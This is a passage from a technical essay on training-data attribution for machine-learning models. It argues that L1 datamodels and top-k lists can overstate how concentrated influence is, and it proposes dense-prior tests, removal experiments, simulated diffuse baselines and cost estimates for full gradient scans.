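which is the L1 penalty when α is 1 and ridge when α is 0. They should tune each fit separately and compare the errors on trained models that they used for neither fitting nor tuning. If ridge predicts as well as L1, the zeros in the L1 fit are not evidence that those examples have no influence.

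Even if L1 predicts better, as it probably did for CIFAR-10, there may still be many weak examples alongside a few strong ones. A method called lava models this mix better. It splits each weight into two parts, with an L1 penalty on one and a ridge penalty on the other. When the columns are uncorrelated, lava divides small weights by a constant and subtracts a fixed amount from large ones. It sets no weight to zero, so it can represent both weak and strong examples.

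Researchers should also refit the datamodel with more trained models. If the number of non-zero weights keeps growing, as it did in the case where all 50,000 images mattered, the earlier count reflected how many models were trained. A growing count doesn't prove that influence is diffuse, because cross-validation can also let in more false positives.

Researchers can also check whether they get the same list of images when they train a second batch of models and fit it separately. In the case above, the strict threshold left about 50 images with non-zero weights. The second batch would also give a list of about 50, but only about two images would be on both. If 50 images had strong effects and the rest had none, the two lists would be nearly identical.

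These comparisons would be useful for *STRIDE*, a recent method. In its largest setting, it uses an L1 penalty and 1,000 subsets to estimate the influence of about 11.4 million examples. *STRIDE* describes the lasso's "highly sparse solutions" as consistent with successful recovery. But with only 1,000 observations, the lasso would generally set more than 99.99 percent of the weights to zero whether or not influence was concentrated.

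The paper also gives a theoretical argument that the number of subsets needed grows in proportion to k·ln(n/k), where k is the number of influential examples and n is the total. This is 617 for k = 50 but reaches 1,000 at about k = 85, even before any constant factor, so the argument doesn't cover a prediction that depends on hundreds of examples. The method's scores also predicted the outputs of retrained models better than other methods' scores did, which is stronger evidence for it. Fitting ridge to the same 1,000 measurements would show how much of that success depends on sparsity.

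### Letting the data choose between sparse and dense

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, developed a more formal test. They start from a prior, a set of assumptions about the weights that the data then revise. Each weight is

- exactly zero, with probability 1 − q, or
- a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ²γ², with probability q.

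Here σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome. The data determine both q, the probability that a predictor matters, and γ, the typical size of a non-zero weight. The researchers explain that without γ, the only way to avoid overfitting would be to drop predictors, and "sparsity would emerge almost by construction".

Before seeing the data, they treat every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They do the same for the share of the outcome's variance that the predictors explain, which for k standardised predictors is

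R² = qkγ² / (qkγ² + 1).

With 100 predictors and an R² of one half, qkγ² must equal 1. This holds when q = 0.05 and γ = 0.45, or when q = 1 and γ = 0.10, so the prior allows the same explanatory power to come from about five large weights or from 100 small ones.

A test of the method used simulated data with 200 observations and 100 predictors, of which 5, 10 or all 100 mattered. The method's estimate of the proportion that mattered was generally right when the predictors explained 25 or 50 percent of the variance, but tended to be too low when they explained only 5 percent. The lasso was reasonably accurate only when few predictors mattered and they explained much of the variance. When all 100 mattered, it greatly overstated sparsity.

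They then applied the method to six well-known economic datasets.

| Outcome | Possible predictors | Observations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 130 | 659 months | Intermediate: q most likely about 0.23 |
| Economic growth across countries | 60 | 90 countries | Dense |
| US stock market returns above the Treasury bill rate | 16 | 68 years | Too little information |
| Returns of individual US stocks | 144 | about 1.4 million | Intermediate |
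| Murder rates in US states | 284 | 576 | Sparse |
| US court rulings on government seizure of property | 138 | 312 | Dense |

Only the murder data clearly favoured a sparse model. For industrial production, q = 0.23 corresponds to about 30 of the 130 predictors, but Giannone and colleagues found that many different combinations were plausible, so the data don't determine which 30. Models limited to five or ten predictors generally predicted new data less well, except for murder rates. Choosing one such model usually did worse than averaging many.

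Giannone and colleagues warn that their test can indicate a dense model when the true model is sparse, if a few important predictors are highly correlated with many irrelevant ones. Datamodels avoid this problem because their predictors are almost uncorrelated.

This also allows a simpler version of the test for datamodels. Let e be the standard error of each least-squares weight and v the variance of the true non-zero weights. The estimated weights should then follow a mixture of two normal distributions, with variance e² for examples with no influence and e² + v for the others. Researchers can estimate q and v by fitting this mixture to all the weights at once.

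Suppose all 50,000 images matter and their true weights have a standard deviation of half a standard error. If only a quarter of the images mattered, with weights twice as large, the estimates would have the same variance but heavier tails, and with 50,000 weights the difference would be easy to detect. If the standard deviation of the true weights were only a tenth of a standard error, the test couldn't tell whether all the images mattered or only a tenth of them did, with weights about three times as large.

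The test tends to overstate sparsity when little of the outcome is predictable. The lasso explained only about 10 percent of the variation in the CIFAR-10 outputs, so a dense result would be more convincing than a sparse one. The test's prior also fits poorly if a few weights are large and thousands are tiny but not zero. A version that draws the non-zero weights from two normal distributions, one wide and one narrow, would suit attribution better. Giannone and colleagues tried it and got similar results on their data.

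### What to report with the top k

A study that lists the top k documents should also report the number of documents scored, the estimated total influence and the sum of the negative scores. It should show how the output changes when researchers remove the top k documents and retrain the model, for many values of k. The next table gives these changes for the million-document example, assuming that the documents' effects are additive and the ranking is perfect.

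| Documents removed | Effect of removing the top-ranked | Effect of removing random documents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| 100,000 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 500,000 | 6.00 | 5.50 |

If a study removed no more than 1,000 documents, the effect would appear to level off, and researchers might conclude that 100 documents held nearly all the influence. But the effect doesn't rise much further until the removals reach a substantial part of the corpus. Removals that large also damage the model in general, as in the toxicity experiment by Coalson and colleagues. Removing the same amount of data at random shows how much of the change comes from having less data.

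Some recent studies use parts of this check. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) describes removing 10 to 40 percent of the fine-tuning data from models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, with a random ranking as the control. Yu and colleagues tested several removal sizes on real facts. At the largest size, removing TRAK's top examples lowered accuracy by 8 points when the ranking used the usual loss and by 40 points when it used negative log-odds. The small effect with the usual loss therefore came from a poor ranking.

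In their paper on *Bergson*, a software library for attribution, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) give an example of why the negative part matters. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens of mostly biosecurity-related text. Filtering out the most influential 10 percent of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10 percent.

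The targeted removal had 21 times the effect of the random one. If every token helped, the ratio couldn't exceed 10, because a tenth of the tokens can't account for more than all of the influence. If the effects are additive, all the tokens together lowered the loss by about 0.03. The top tenth lowered it by 0.062, and the rest raised it by about 0.03. The random effect is so small that a slight error in measuring it would change these figures considerably, but reporting only a share of the positive influence would clearly be misleading here.

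Many papers instead test their scores with the linear datamodeling score, which is a poor check on concentration. In the million-document example, the 100 strong documents cause 99 percent of the variation between models trained on random halves of the corpus. A method that gave all the remaining documents a score of zero would have a linear datamodeling score of about 0.99 while missing 91 percent of the influence.

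The totals are also only as accurate as the scores. Quirke and colleagues tested four methods against the outputs of 400 retrained copies of GPT-2. MAGIC, which calculates influence through every step of training, had a linear datamodeling score of 0.98. SOURCE, which approximates this calculation, scored 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. TrackStar also rescales gradients, so adding up its scores doesn't give a total influence. Jiao and colleagues consider this kind of evaluation infeasible for larger models because it requires retraining the model hundreds of times.

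Summed scores can differ from a group's real effect, as Matlin and colleagues also stress, so the estimated total needs support from at least one removal test.

### Running the pipeline on diffuse data

The most direct check is to run the whole pipeline on data where influence is known to be diffuse. For a datamodel, researchers can keep the real record of which examples each model trained on and replace the models' outputs with artificial ones. To calculate these, they give every example a small weight drawn from a normal distribution, then add enough noise to make the outputs as unpredictable as the real ones. They then run the same regression with the same rule for choosing λ. If the artificial data give 50 non-zero weights and the real data give 60, the short list is hardly evidence of concentration.

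Giannone and colleagues published a version of this check, using simulations in which all 100 predictors mattered. The check depends on realistic assumptions about the weights and the noise, so researchers should try several sets of assumptions.

A study can also simulate scores to estimate how much concentration errors alone would produce. Suppose a million documents each have an influence of 0.00001, and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Any 1 percent of the documents accounts for 1 percent of the influence, but the 1 percent with the highest scores would account for about 6 percent of the total of the positive scores. A reported share of 6 percent would be consistent with every document having equal influence.

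Testing the filter requires real text. Researchers could plant a trait in thousands of differently worded documents, each too weak to produce it alone, and run the usual search. They would also have to confirm that the planted text caused the trait. Sindlinger and colleagues ran this kind of check for grammar and facts by training a second model without the relevant sentences and checking that it no longer preferred the correct answer. They note that a model may learn a property by combining other evidence, so that no set of removed sentences would fully isolate it.

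Existing benchmarks mostly plant concentrated sources. Jiao and colleagues hide fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones, so a method that always returns a short list has an advantage. The library by Quirke and colleagues includes made-up facts for testing whether a method retrieves the text that supports them. CATT has the most diffuse support, but its 50 documents per fact are still 2 percent of a corpus of 2,500. A benchmark with much more diffuse support would show whether a pipeline can report diffuse influence.

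### What full scans now cost

A full scan makes the checks for filters unnecessary. Computing a training gradient takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The next table uses this rule for a GPU that performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs an assumed $2 per hour. It leaves out storage, approximating the Hessian and comparing the gradients with the queries.

| Text scored | Parameters | GPU-hours | Cost |
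|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 rejected sequences of 512 tokens | 70 billion | 1.5 | $3 |
| 10 million random sequences of 512 tokens | 70 billion | 1,500 | $3,000 |
| The 160 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues searched | 8 billion | 5,300 | $11,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 70 billion | 4.4 million | $9 million |

Almost any study can compute influence scores for a sample of the training examples its filter rejected, and a full scan is practical for a medium-sized model with a modest corpus. For the largest models, a full scan still takes a lot of computation.

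Storage is the other major requirement. The compressed gradients of Chang and colleagues took up 87 terabytes. *LoRIF*, by Li and colleagues, used up to 20 times less storage than LoGRA, an earlier method of compressing gradients. In one test with 233,000 examples and 1,000 queries, LoGRA took 211 seconds, 96 percent of which was spent loading gradients, while *LoRIF* took 7 seconds. These times don't include computing the gradients.

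The library by Quirke and colleagues can discard each gradient after scoring it instead of storing it, as Grosse and colleagues did. This works for corpora of any size, but new queries require another pass over the corpus. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, the library could run EK-FAC on models with up to 14 billion parameters, and a simpler method without the Hessian on models with up to 72 billion.

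Developers could also collect gradients while they train a model, which Quirke and colleagues estimate would make training take about 17 percent longer. These gradients would capture the influence of documents that the model learned from early in training. They wouldn't replace a scan of the finished model, because they would come from the model as it was at each step.
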